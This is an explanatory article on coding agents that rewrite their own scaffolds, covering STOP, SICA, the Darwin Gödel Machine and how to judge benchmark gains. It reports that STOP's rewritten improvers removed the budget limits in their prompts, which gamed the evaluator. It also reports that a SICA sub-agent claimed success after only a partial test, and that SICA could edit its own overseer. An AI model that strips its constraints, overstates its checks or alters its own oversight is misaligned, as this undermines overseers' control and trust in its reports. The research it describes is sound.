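# Coding systems that rewrite their own code-generation pipeline: how they work and how to judge whether they improve

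## Models, scaffolds and the self-improvement loop

Some coding systems use a language model to rewrite the software around the model. The system proposes a change to its own prompts, tools or control logic, a set of tests scores the changed version, and the system builds further changes on versions that score well. Researchers usually call this self-improvement. The idea is old, but the working systems are recent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) searched for papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. They found fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

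The base model is the trained language model inside a coding system. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. The scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a harness, is all the code and text around the base model. Together, the base model and scaffold make an agent. Most systems that people describe as rewriting themselves rewrite only the scaffold.

### From a bug report to a patch

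A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so a coding agent needs a scaffold that does these things when the model's output calls for them. The scaffold can be very short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a teaching agent called Ark whose central loop is 18 lines of Python. Valente tried it on ten small maintenance tasks in a toy online shop.

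One task was to fix an off-by-one error in the catalogue's pagination. Ark sends the model the bug report and a system prompt (standing instructions about its role and the format of its replies). The reply must name exactly one action: list the files, read a file, search for a string, run the tests, or finish. The scaffold carries out the action, stores the output, and sends the model a new prompt that includes it. A "finish" reply must also contain a patch, which lists lines to delete and their replacements. Ark checks the patch, applies it and runs the tests. Fixing the pagination bug took six tool calls and 18 seconds.

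Much scaffold code controls what the model reads. Language models keep nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend whatever matters each time. Ark resends the task, a short summary of the files and searches so far, and the four latest steps in full. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's production coding agent. One request to Codex can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the transcript can outgrow the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Past a set length, Codex replaces the transcript with a shorter version. Scaffolds can also differ in how they find the right code. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy drawn from agents' source code, distinguishes several methods: the model can call search tools, or the scaffold can build an index in advance, search by meaning, or paste a map of the repository into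 the first prompt.

The scaffold also contains the stopping rule. Codex ends its turn when the model returns a message without a tool call. Ark stops at "finish" or when it reaches a step limit.

Small decisions of this kind matter more than one might expect. During Ark's development, the model sometimes wrote a correct change with the wrong line counts in the patch header, which makes Git reject the patch, so Valente had the scaffold recount the lines. The model also patched files it had never read, so Valente added a sentence to the system prompt forbidding that. This was one of the additions that took the prompt from 13 lines to 33, and in making such changes Valente was already carrying out the self-improvement loop by hand.

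Ark solved eight of the ten tasks in a single run of each, using a small OpenAI model. One of the two tasks it failed was to reject orders that lacked a customer or products. Ark's patch passed every test the agent could run. But Valente had withheld some tests, and when one of them supplied a customer record with no ID, the patched program raised the wrong kind of error. An evaluator (whatever scores a version of the system) that had only the visible tests would have recorded a success.

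Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real bug reports in three setups. The model fixed 2.67% of the bugs when a retrieval system picked out likely files and the model had no chance to interact, 11% with a plain Linux command line, and 18% with purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The first improvement also took much more computation, raising the cost per bug fixed from $0.13 to $1.46, so it is weak evidence about scaffold design. The second is better evidence because the cost rose only to $1.67. The model is long out of date, but the comparison still shows that a scaffold can affect results on its own, because the weights were identical throughout.

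### One turn of the loop

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\Sigma$ for the scaffold and $t$ for the version. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A scaffold update produces a new $\Sigma_{t+1}$ and leaves $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$, while a weight update produces a new $\theta_{t+1}$ and leaves $\Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t$. With this notation, anyone who reports that "the agent improved" has to specify which of the two changed.

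The goal of a scaffold search is to find the $\Sigma$ with the highest expected score:

$$J(\theta, \Sigma) = \mathbb{E}[r(\tau, x)]$$

A task $x$ comes from some distribution of tasks, the agent's run on it produces a record $\tau$ of everything the agent did, and $r$ is the score of that run. $J$ is the average score over the random choice of task and the randomness in the model's output. Nobody can compute $J$ exactly, so a loop estimates it from a limited number of runs on a limited number of tasks.

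Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, give a bare version of the loop, in which an improver (the program that proposes changes) works on the scaffold of a separate task agent:

1. Run the starting scaffolds on a set of tasks. Store their code, scores and full execution records in a folder.
2. Let the improver read whatever it needs from the folder and write one or more new scaffolds.
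3. Throw out any that do not run.
4. Score the rest on the same tasks and store the results in the folder.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then test the best scaffolds on tasks that the improver has never had access to.

A typical run scores about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. This version discards very little, while others keep a change only if it beats the current best. Tasks that aren't used to propose or choose changes, like those in step 5, are called held-out tasks.

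Step 2 depends heavily on what the improver can read. In a text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues gave it only the earlier code and scores, and the median scaffold it wrote reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding summaries written by a language model barely helped (34.9%). Access to the raw execution records, which often show where a scaffold failed, raised the median to 50.0%.

Some failures are not caused by the scaffold, so Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, put a separate diagnosis step before the step that proposes scaffold edits. If the model outputs the right fix but the editing tool rejects its format, the scaffold is at fault and an edit may help. If every tool works but every retry still gets the logic wrong, the model is the more likely cause, and their framework proposes no edit.

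### What a loop may change

Systems called self-improving differ widely in what they can change. At the more limited end, FunSearch uses a language model to evolve a function inside a fixed program, producing a better algorithm for an outside problem. Meta-Harness changes the scaffold of a task agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a coding agent that edits its own repository. In other systems, such as the early Self-Taught Optimizer, the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) puts the more recent Hyperagents in this group. STaR leaves code alone and trains the model on its own worked solutions that reach the right answer.

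| What the loop changes | Example | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Only an output program | FunSearch | Weights, scaffold and improver |
| A task agent's scaffold | Meta-Harness | The task agent's weights; the improver, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 |
| The agent's own scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine | Weights; the rules for storing versions and picking which to modify |
| The improver's code | Hyperagents | Weights |
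| The weights | STaR | Scaffold and training procedure |

The second row is self-improvement only in a loose sense. In the text-classification experiment, the task agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, while a much stronger commercial model wrote its scaffolds. This is a good way to get a better classifier, but the classifier did not improve itself. In the third row, one program both performs the task and rewrites the scaffold, so a better file-editing tool helps it fix the next bug and may also help it make the next self-edit.

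The evaluator is not in the first column. Chen and colleagues call self-refinement "bounded" when a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and nearly all the work they survey is of this kind.

### From proof to testing

The idea of self-improving machines goes back to the 1960s. I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines than itself would set off an "intelligence explosion", and Marvin Minsky, writing in *Scientific American* in 1966, expected programs with a real capacity for self-improvement to start a rapid evolution. Neither offered an algorithm. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, though by Ren and colleagues' account it relied on its user to judge the results and remove the bad ones.

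Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to remove the human with logic. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its rewards and its own initial code. Its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life:

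$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the time step and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at that step. The proof searcher tries pairs of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof until it proves that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

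An unmodified machine would go on searching, so the utility of leaving the code as it is already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes the comparison has therefore beaten every later alternative the machine could have found. Schmidhuber concludes that such a change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. It can never prove some of them because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A more practical limit, which Schmidhuber also concedes, is that a real machine has limited time and memory to find its proofs.

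For agents built on language models, the practical limit is decisive, because the effect of a change seems very hard to derive from axioms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether it helps depends on how the model was trained and on the tasks, and a tool that suits one set-up can confuse the agent in another. Yang and colleagues found that their agent fixed 12.0% of the bugs when it had a search command that showed results one at a time, as a text editor would, and 15.7% when it had no search command. The command hurt performance because the agent tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget.

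Current systems run the new version and count the tasks it solves, instead of proving that it is better. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from this substitution of testing for proof. Testing makes the loop feasible but loses the guarantee, because a test result covers only the tasks and runs in the test, whereas a proof would cover everything the axioms describe. Testing can also lead a system to accept a change that helps now but blocks a better one later, which the Gödel machine's comparison rules out.

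### What the tests consist of

SWE-bench, one of three commonly used benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets a project's code and a description of a real issue, and it succeeds if the relevant tests pass after its patch is applied. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected to avoid unsolvable ones. A weakness of SWE-bench is that it is so well known that Zhang and colleagues think models were probably exposed to it in training.

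Polyglot covers several languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and most of its tasks require writing a solution from scratch in one file. It comes from the developer of Aider, an open-source coding agent. In Terminal-Bench, the agent completes tasks at a command line, and automatic tests check the results. Lee and colleagues use its second version.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt. The share solved by at least one of $k$ attempts is pass@k. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

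$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. If one agent has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and another always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 20%. With five attempts per task, the first reaches 67% and the second stays at 20%. A rise in pass@1 might mean that an agent can now solve new tasks, or only that it now reliably solves tasks it used to solve by luck. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) measures pass@k before and after a scaffold search to help distinguish these cases.

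A high pass@k is also of limited use without a way to identify the successful attempt. The Polyglot leaderboard reports a "pass@2" in which the agent reads the test results before its second try, so the attempts are not independent and the formula does not apply. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 on the same tasks, without letting the agent see the tests, so their figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

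### Better at tasks, better at improving

All of these benchmarks measure how well an agent solves tasks, not whether it has become better at improving agents. Testing that would mean giving the old improver and the new one the same starting scaffold and budget, then comparing the quality of the scaffolds they produce.

Zhang and colleagues openly assume that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at editing itself, because editing a coding agent is a coding task. The assumption has some merit, since an agent that botches file edits will also botch them in its own repository. But a SWE-bench task comes with a description of the problem, written by a person who noticed it. An agent editing itself has to find the problem and choose what to change, and SWE-bench does little to test that skill.

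Writers disagree about how much of this the word "recursive" requires. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey with the same title as Chen and colleagues', argue that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive self-improvement. Meta-Harness is an example. Its improver is the same program running the same model in round twenty as in round one, except that it has more files to read. Its best score can still climb over those rounds, and a graph of that climb would look much like the graph from a system that was getting better at improving itself.

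## Building a program that improves itself

Unlike Meta-Harness, which runs the same improver in every round, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) uses each round's improver to produce the next one. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built it around an early version of GPT-4 in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But its initial improver is only about twenty lines long, which makes STOP the easiest self-improving system to follow from beginning to end.

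### Utility, improver and meta-utility

A task in STOP is a pair $(u, s)$. Here $s$ is a short program, stored as text, and $u$ is a utility that scores any program offered as a replacement. The utility comes in two forms: a function that the improver can call to get a score, and a description that the language model can read, usually a shortened copy of the function's source code. An improver $I$ takes the utility, the program and a language model $L$, and returns a new program $s'$ that ought to score higher:

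$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

The first improver, which the researchers wrote by hand, is the seed. Stripped down, it works like this:

```python
def improve(program, utility, model):
    prompt = ("Write a better version of: " + program
              + " Scoring code: " + utility.description)
    candidates = model.sample(prompt, n=6, temperature=0.7)
    return max(candidates, key=utility.score)
```

The temperature controls how random the model's output is, so the six candidates usually differ. The seed scores all six and returns the best.

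To judge an improver, STOP runs it on a set $D$ of tasks and averages the scores of the programs it returns. This average is the improver's meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L))$$

Like any other utility, the meta-utility takes the text of a program and returns a number. An improver can therefore work on itself without special machinery, by taking its own source code as $s$ and the meta-utility as $u$.

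### One round of self-improvement

The whole of STOP is one update, which it repeats a fixed number of times:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The old improver $I_{t-1}$ appears twice. Outside the brackets it is a running program, and inside them it is the text of that same program. A round goes as follows:

1. The current improver receives its own source code as the program to improve and the meta-utility as the score to raise.
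2. It puts both into a prompt, and the model returns several rewritten improvers.
3. It calls the meta-utility on each rewrite. Every such call runs the rewrite on all the tasks in $D$, scores the programs that come out, and averages the scores.
4. It returns the rewrite with the highest average. This becomes $I_t$, which runs the next round.

Suppose there are three tasks, and the model returns three rewrites of the seed. All the scores here are invented.

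| Improver | Task A | Task B | Task C | Meta-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite 1: samples at three temperatures | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite 2: changes characters at random | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rewrite 3: crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.90 is the score of a program that rewrite 1 produced for task A, not of rewrite 1's own code. Rewrite 1 has the highest average, so it becomes $I_1$ even though it does worse than the seed on task C. In round two, $I_1$ samples new versions of itself at three temperatures, where the seed would have used one.

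The seed picks only from the new candidates and never compares them with the program it started from. If the model had returned just rewrites 2 and 3, the seed would have chosen rewrite 2, and the meta-utility would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.30.

A high average on a few tasks may not carry over to other tasks of the same kind. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024), in the final version of *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, prove a bound on the difference. With $n$ tasks drawn independently from a distribution, there is a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that the meta-utility of every improver up to $l$ characters long is within

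$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{l \ln c + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its expected utility on new tasks, where $c$ is the number of distinct characters. For improvers of up to 2,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 characters and 95% confidence, getting $\epsilon$ down to 0.1 takes about 920,000 tasks. The main STOP experiment used five copies of one task. The bound covers the worst case, and real improvers may generalize far better, but only a test on new tasks can show whether they do.

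### Why the seed is simple and the budget is fixed

The researchers kept the seed short because, during self-improvement, the model reads the improver's code inside a prompt that the same code generates. A longer seed would make this nesting harder to follow and each call more expensive. They also wanted to leave room for invention, so the seed's prompt asks for a novel, non-trivial change. They tried several versions and kept the one that seemed to draw the most novel proposals from GPT-4.

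The description of the utility gives the model its objective. When the researchers replaced the source code with plain English, GPT-4 made fewer non-trivial improvements. The description of the meta-utility shows that it is an average over tasks but leaves out the tasks themselves. GPT-4 therefore could not write a solution to the test problem directly into the improver, although selection could still favour improvers that happened to suit that problem.

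The description also states the budget. In one printed example, an improver may call the meta-utility 37 times, and each call tries a rewrite on five tasks. On each task, the rewrite may call the model six times and get up to six answers per call. In practice, a round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4, so STOP suits only problems that a computer can score quickly and with little compute. The researchers first put the limits in the seed's prompt, but later rounds of rewriting removed them, which is one way of gaming an evaluator.

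Without a budget, an improver could raise its score just by calling the model more often. A budget sets the same limit for every improver, but some use less of it than others. The seed makes a single call for six answers and leaves the other five calls unused. A rewrite that uses more of those calls has an advantage over the seed even if its method is otherwise no better.

### What GPT-4 wrote

GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and works further on each. One version prompts the model for ten rewrites and keeps the best three. It then prompts for five refinements of each at a lower temperature and returns the one with the highest score. This resembles Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold published after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

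Genetic algorithms, which combine pieces of good programs and make small changes to the results, were also common. Many of GPT-4's versions spliced two programs at an arbitrary point and replaced random letters, which almost never produces working code. The better versions had the language model make the changes.

GPT-4 also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program in order to get away from a dead end. If the utility falls by $d$, the search accepts the new program with probability

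$$P = e^{-d/T}$$

and lowers $T$ as it goes on, so that it becomes stricter. In one of GPT-4's implementations, $T$ starts at 1, and a program that scores 0.1 lower has a 90% chance of acceptance. That implementation also returns the last program it accepted, which need not be the best one it found.

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that none of these search methods is new. They see the novelty in a model choosing the methods and applying them to its own scaffold without a person's help. The proposals became less inventive over the rounds, and later ones mostly refined an existing idea, for example by storing scores to avoid computing them twice.

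One improver from the tenth round shows how the changes built up. The first change made the temperature depend on how much of the budget was left. The next stopped the search after three attempts without progress and varied the number of samples. The seventh round added a random choice between the normal temperature and a doubled one, and the eighth added a counter that tracked which of the two produced more improvements. The finished program also keeps a list of the three best solutions so far.

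The printed code does a simpler search than the description suggests. It builds its prompt once, before the search begins, and includes the original program in it, so every request shows the model that program and never one of the three best. The list affects only how many samples the improver requests and which results count as progress. In effect, the improver samples repeatedly from one prompt at changing temperatures and keeps the best answer. The beam search described above instead gives the model its own best attempts to work on.

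### The parity experiment

The researchers wanted a problem that was hard, quick to score and not so well known that GPT-4 would have memorized the answer. They chose learning parity with noise. A program receives 100 strings of ten bits, each labeled according to whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd or even, but about 5% of the labels are wrong. The program must then label 20 new strings. Guessing gets half of them right. Ten bits allow only 1,024 possible sets of positions, so a program can do well by trying them all if it finishes within the time limit.

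Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4. They tested the improvers from each round on 50 instances of the problem not used during the improvement. Programs from the seed improver averaged 61%. The mean score over the five runs rose during the first three rounds.

Two baselines put that rise in context. The first improver makes a single attempt and never calls the utility. It scored 57.7%, or 49.6% if attempts that ended in an error are included. The second, a greedy improver, makes the largest request allowed, keeps the best result, and repeats from there until the budget runs out. It scored 64.2%. The greedy baseline matters more because it shows what an obvious way of using the whole budget can achieve. A rewritten improver's design deserves credit only if it beats 64.2%, not just 61%, and with five runs a small margin would not be convincing.

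### Transfer to new tasks

The researchers then ran one of the better improvers from the fourth round, unchanged, on five tasks that had not influenced it. In string grid distance, a program must construct a string at a given distance from another. In quadratic assignment, it must place facilities at locations at the lowest total cost, here with added preferences. In 3-SAT, it must find true or false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. In max-cut, it must split a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. The fifth task was parity without the wrong labels.

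| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better on all five, so its gains were not specific to noisy parity. Its code suggests that they came from sampling the model in three batches, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, whereas the seed samples one batch at 0.7. A later line recalculates the temperatures from the scores, but it has no effect because Python is already looping over the original list.

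The improved improver picks the best of roughly three times as many candidates as the seed does, which alone could explain much of the difference in the table. If each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being good, a batch of six has a 47% chance of containing at least one good candidate, and three such batches have an 85% chance. The different temperatures may also help, but testing that would require giving the seed three batches at 0.7, a comparison the table does not include.

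The 3-SAT result looks most impressive, but the printed scoring code gives a program zero overall if it takes more than ten milliseconds on any one of 100 formulas. A slightly faster program can therefore jump from zero to a high score, and picking from more candidates makes it more likely that one is fast enough. Quadratic assignment, which doesn't have this all-or-nothing rule, improved by only 1.5 points.

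### When the model is too weak

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with GPT-3.5, running STOP 25 times. The average score fell over the rounds, and only three runs (12%) gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4 at improving the scaffold, even though it scored slightly higher with the seed improver under the experiment's time limit, 65% to GPT-4's 61%. The researchers attributed GPT-4's lower starting score mainly to its more complicated programs, which more often ran out of time. One program trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

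GPT-3.5's ideas were mostly reasonable, and often the same as GPT-4's, but its code was too simple or wrong. In one type of failure, an improver had a small chance of replacing random bits of text on each line. If that chance is 1%, a ten-line solution stays intact 90% of the time, but a fifty-line improver only 61% of the time. Because the meta-utility consists of scores on short solutions, such an improver could appear harmless and then break its own, longer code in the next round.

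Other runs got stuck. When most of the rewrites did harm, the highest score could go to an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Once STOP selected that improver, the code stopped changing.

Mixtral, an open model the researchers added for the final version, also got worse, though more slowly. It was poor at improving solutions, and its changes to the improver were mostly small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt or adding documentation.

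*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) later found something similar in a different kind of loop, where models revise their answers to reasoning problems using their own feedback. A Gemma model with one billion parameters often turned correct answers into wrong ones. The study also cites work in which models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did improve themselves, so the size at which self-improvement starts to work probably depends on the task and the model family. When running such a loop, it is safest to record the starting scaffold's score and be ready to return to that scaffold.

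### Why a round can make things worse

Even with GPT-4, performance in individual runs could fall as well as rise. Some of this is chance, because both the model's answers and the problem instances vary. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at improving task programs may not be better at improving itself. STOP selects for the first ability and relies on the second following from it. It also keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad choice becomes the starting point for the next round, with no earlier version to return to.

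Their theoretical appendix contains a score that would measure both abilities. It uses a maximizer $M$, which is an improver that needs no starting program. With probability $\lambda$, the maximizer works on the tasks and receives its average score there, $\tilde{u}(M)$. Otherwise it writes a successor $M'$, with this same combined score as the target, and the successor goes through the procedure in its place. The expected score is therefore

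$$\mathbb{E}[u^{\lambda}(M)] = \lambda\,\tilde{u}(M) + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[u^{\lambda}(M')]$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the evaluations test the maximizer on tasks. In the other half, the maximizer writes a successor, and another coin toss decides whether to test that successor or have it write its own. A quarter of all evaluations test the first successor, and an eighth test the second. The definition isn't circular, because each chain ends at a test on tasks. The experiments used the ordinary meta-utility, which takes less compute.

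The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence that STOP became better at improving itself. A more direct test would be a fixed-improver control, in which the seed makes every edit:

$$I_t = I_0(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

If this produced equally good improvers, the changes to the improver would have contributed nothing to later rounds. Neither baseline tests this, because neither edits an improver.

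Zelikman and colleagues called STOP recursively self-improving code generation but said it was not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4's weights never change. They also doubted that its scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand. Still, STOP meets a condition that *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets for improving the improver, which is that the changed procedure must control later attempts at improvement.

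### What later systems changed

STOP's improver rewrites programs of a few dozen lines and has no tools of its own. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), later systems such as Gödel Agent and SICA went further by changing the agent's own implementation or the logic that runs it. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts a task agent and a meta-agent into one program and lets the meta-agent edit both. This design is meant to avoid the assumption, which STOP also makes, that a system good at a task is good at modifying itself. Some newer systems also keep an archive of earlier versions, so they don't have to start the next round from the result of a bad one.

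Researchers have since tested the improver more directly. *SelfSearch* (2026) includes a fixed-improver control, and *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) runs an original and an updated improver from the same starting system. Both report a modest advantage for the changed improver.

The tasks have also become more realistic. Zelikman and colleagues decided against using SWE-bench because scoring every candidate improver on it would have cost too much, but they expected cheaper computation to make such tests possible. By 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine used SWE-bench tasks.

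## Letting a coding agent edit its own repository

Unlike STOP's improver, a coding agent can open files and run commands. Its own scaffold is an ordinary code repository, so improving it is much like adding a feature to any other project. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, therefore expected the first truly self-improving agents to be coding agents.

Earlier systems let the model change less code. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a fixed meta-agent rewrites a single function of a separate task agent. Gödel Agent changes small parts of itself while it runs, using tools made for that purpose. Its evaluation used language and mathematics questions instead of software tasks.

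The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) came out about a month apart in 2025. Both let a general coding agent edit its whole Python codebase. They differ in which version makes the next edit and in how the system decides what to change.

### SICA: the best version so far writes the next one

SICA starts with an agent that can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and do arithmetic. This main agent hands work to sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. Each sub-agent returns only a short result, which keeps the details of its work out of the main agent's context window. Every 30 seconds a separate model call, the overseer, checks the run and can send a warning or cancel a stuck sub-agent. SICA can edit all of this code, including the overseer's.

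One round has three steps:

1. Run the newest version on every benchmark, and store its scores, costs and times in an archive.
2. Find the version with the highest utility so far.
3. Ask that version to study the archive, choose an improvement and write it into the code.

In one round that Robeyns and colleagues published, the third step took about ten minutes. A sub-agent compared earlier versions, looked at the problems they had done best and worst on, consulted a reasoning model twice, and recommended a tool for summarizing file changes. A coding sub-agent wrote the tool and some tests, then fixed errors until the tests passed. Another coding sub-agent tried to check the work by running the whole agent, but the run timed out after two minutes, so it tested only the tool and reported success. The next benchmark run was therefore the first real test of the complete new version.

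### What SICA's utility rewards

SICA's utility combines the score with the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. An agent gets no credit for cost once it spends $10 on a problem, and no credit for time if it reaches 300 seconds, when SICA stops it. A timeout also halves the remaining utility.

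The starting agent fixed 17% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs in the sample, at an average of $1.91 and 130.2 seconds per problem. Version 14 fixed 53%, at $2.20 and 117.1 seconds. Leaving out the timeout penalty, which nobody can work out from averages, the formula gives:

| Part of the utility | Starting agent | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.085 | 0.265 |
| Cost | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Time | 0.142 | 0.152 |
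| Total | 0.429 | 0.612 |

This calculation combines costs and times averaged over all four benchmarks in the run with scores from SWE-bench alone. With the mean score on the four benchmarks instead, the utility rises only from 0.593 to 0.657, because the other three scores changed much less. Version 12 gets 0.670 by the same estimate. It fixed fewer SWE-bench bugs than version 14 (44%), but was cheaper and faster.

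The formula is flawed because it rewards an agent for quitting early on tasks it is unlikely to solve. An agent that gave up on every task immediately, at no cost, would have a utility of 0.5, more than the starting agent's 0.429 in the table. Anyone reusing the formula can fix this by giving credit for low cost and speed only on solved tasks.

### From 17% to 53%

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Most of the agent used Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025. The benchmarks were 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, and two sets made for the experiment, one testing file editing and the other testing finding where a name is defined in code.

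The SWE-bench score rose from 17% to 53%, and the last version scored 51%. (With 50 tasks marked right or wrong, one run can only produce even percentages, so these figures presumably involve some averaging or exclusions.) LiveCodeBench went from 65% to 71% over the full run. The path was uneven:

| Version | Change that produced it | SWE-bench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17% |
| 3 | A choice of ways to edit files, including by diff | 22% |
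| 4 | Simpler tests for the tool that checks diffs | 38% |
| 8 | Shorter diffs in the output | 27% |
| 9 | A tool that finds definitions by parsing the code | 47% |
| 12 | A quick text search before the parsing | 44% |
| 13 | Diffs shortened according to context | 27% |
| 14 | Parsing only the relevant parts of a file | 53% |

Some of these changes make sense as improvements. The starting agent could only overwrite whole files, which is slow and uses a lot of text, so SICA's first changes gave it quicker ways to edit. But the jump at version 4 seems unlikely to come from simplifying some tests, and much of the movement between neighbouring versions is probably chance. The rise over the whole run is too large for chance alone, particularly since the last two versions both scored above 50%.

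The time limit of five minutes per problem also makes the result harder to interpret. Robeyns and colleagues say that it probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper editing. An agent that edits faster can finish tasks it would otherwise have run out of time on. The same tools might help much less with the longer limits usual on SWE-bench.

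Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get ideas from the agent that were both new and workable. A bad idea led to a long editing session and an even more expensive benchmark run, and early ideas strongly influenced later ones. All 14 changes on their list concern editing files or finding code. SICA always has its best version make the next edit, which probably narrows the range of ideas further.

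### Where a scaffold had little to add

Another SICA run used AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The agent wrote itself a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and several ways of checking answers, but its average score barely changed.

The starting agent averaged 76% on the two benchmarks. On its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, so the scaffold did worse than one of its components. In many runs, the main agent simply passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids can interrupt a model already trained to reason.

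Running the model by itself before starting a scaffold search is worthwhile, because a scaffold can help much less on a self-contained mathematics question than on a SWE-bench task.

### DGM: an archive with many possible parents

Zhang and colleagues started DGM with a simpler agent than SICA's. It had only a command line and an editor that could view or replace whole files. A round works like this:

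1. Draw a parent from the archive.
2. Give the record of one of its failures to another model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes a single change.
3. Have the parent make that change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the resulting child, and add it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

DGM keeps the child even if it scores lower than its parent, because a change that hurts performance now may become useful after a later change.

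DGM chooses parents at random, but not with equal chances. An agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that DGM has not tried much. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. The starting agent, which solves 20%, would have a weight of 0.047 if it had no children, so DGM would be about ten times less likely to pick it. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, almost the same as the starting agent's. No weight is zero, so DGM can always return to an old version.

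Nothing in SICA's method would make it return to a weaker version. In DGM's SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

### How DGM decides what to change

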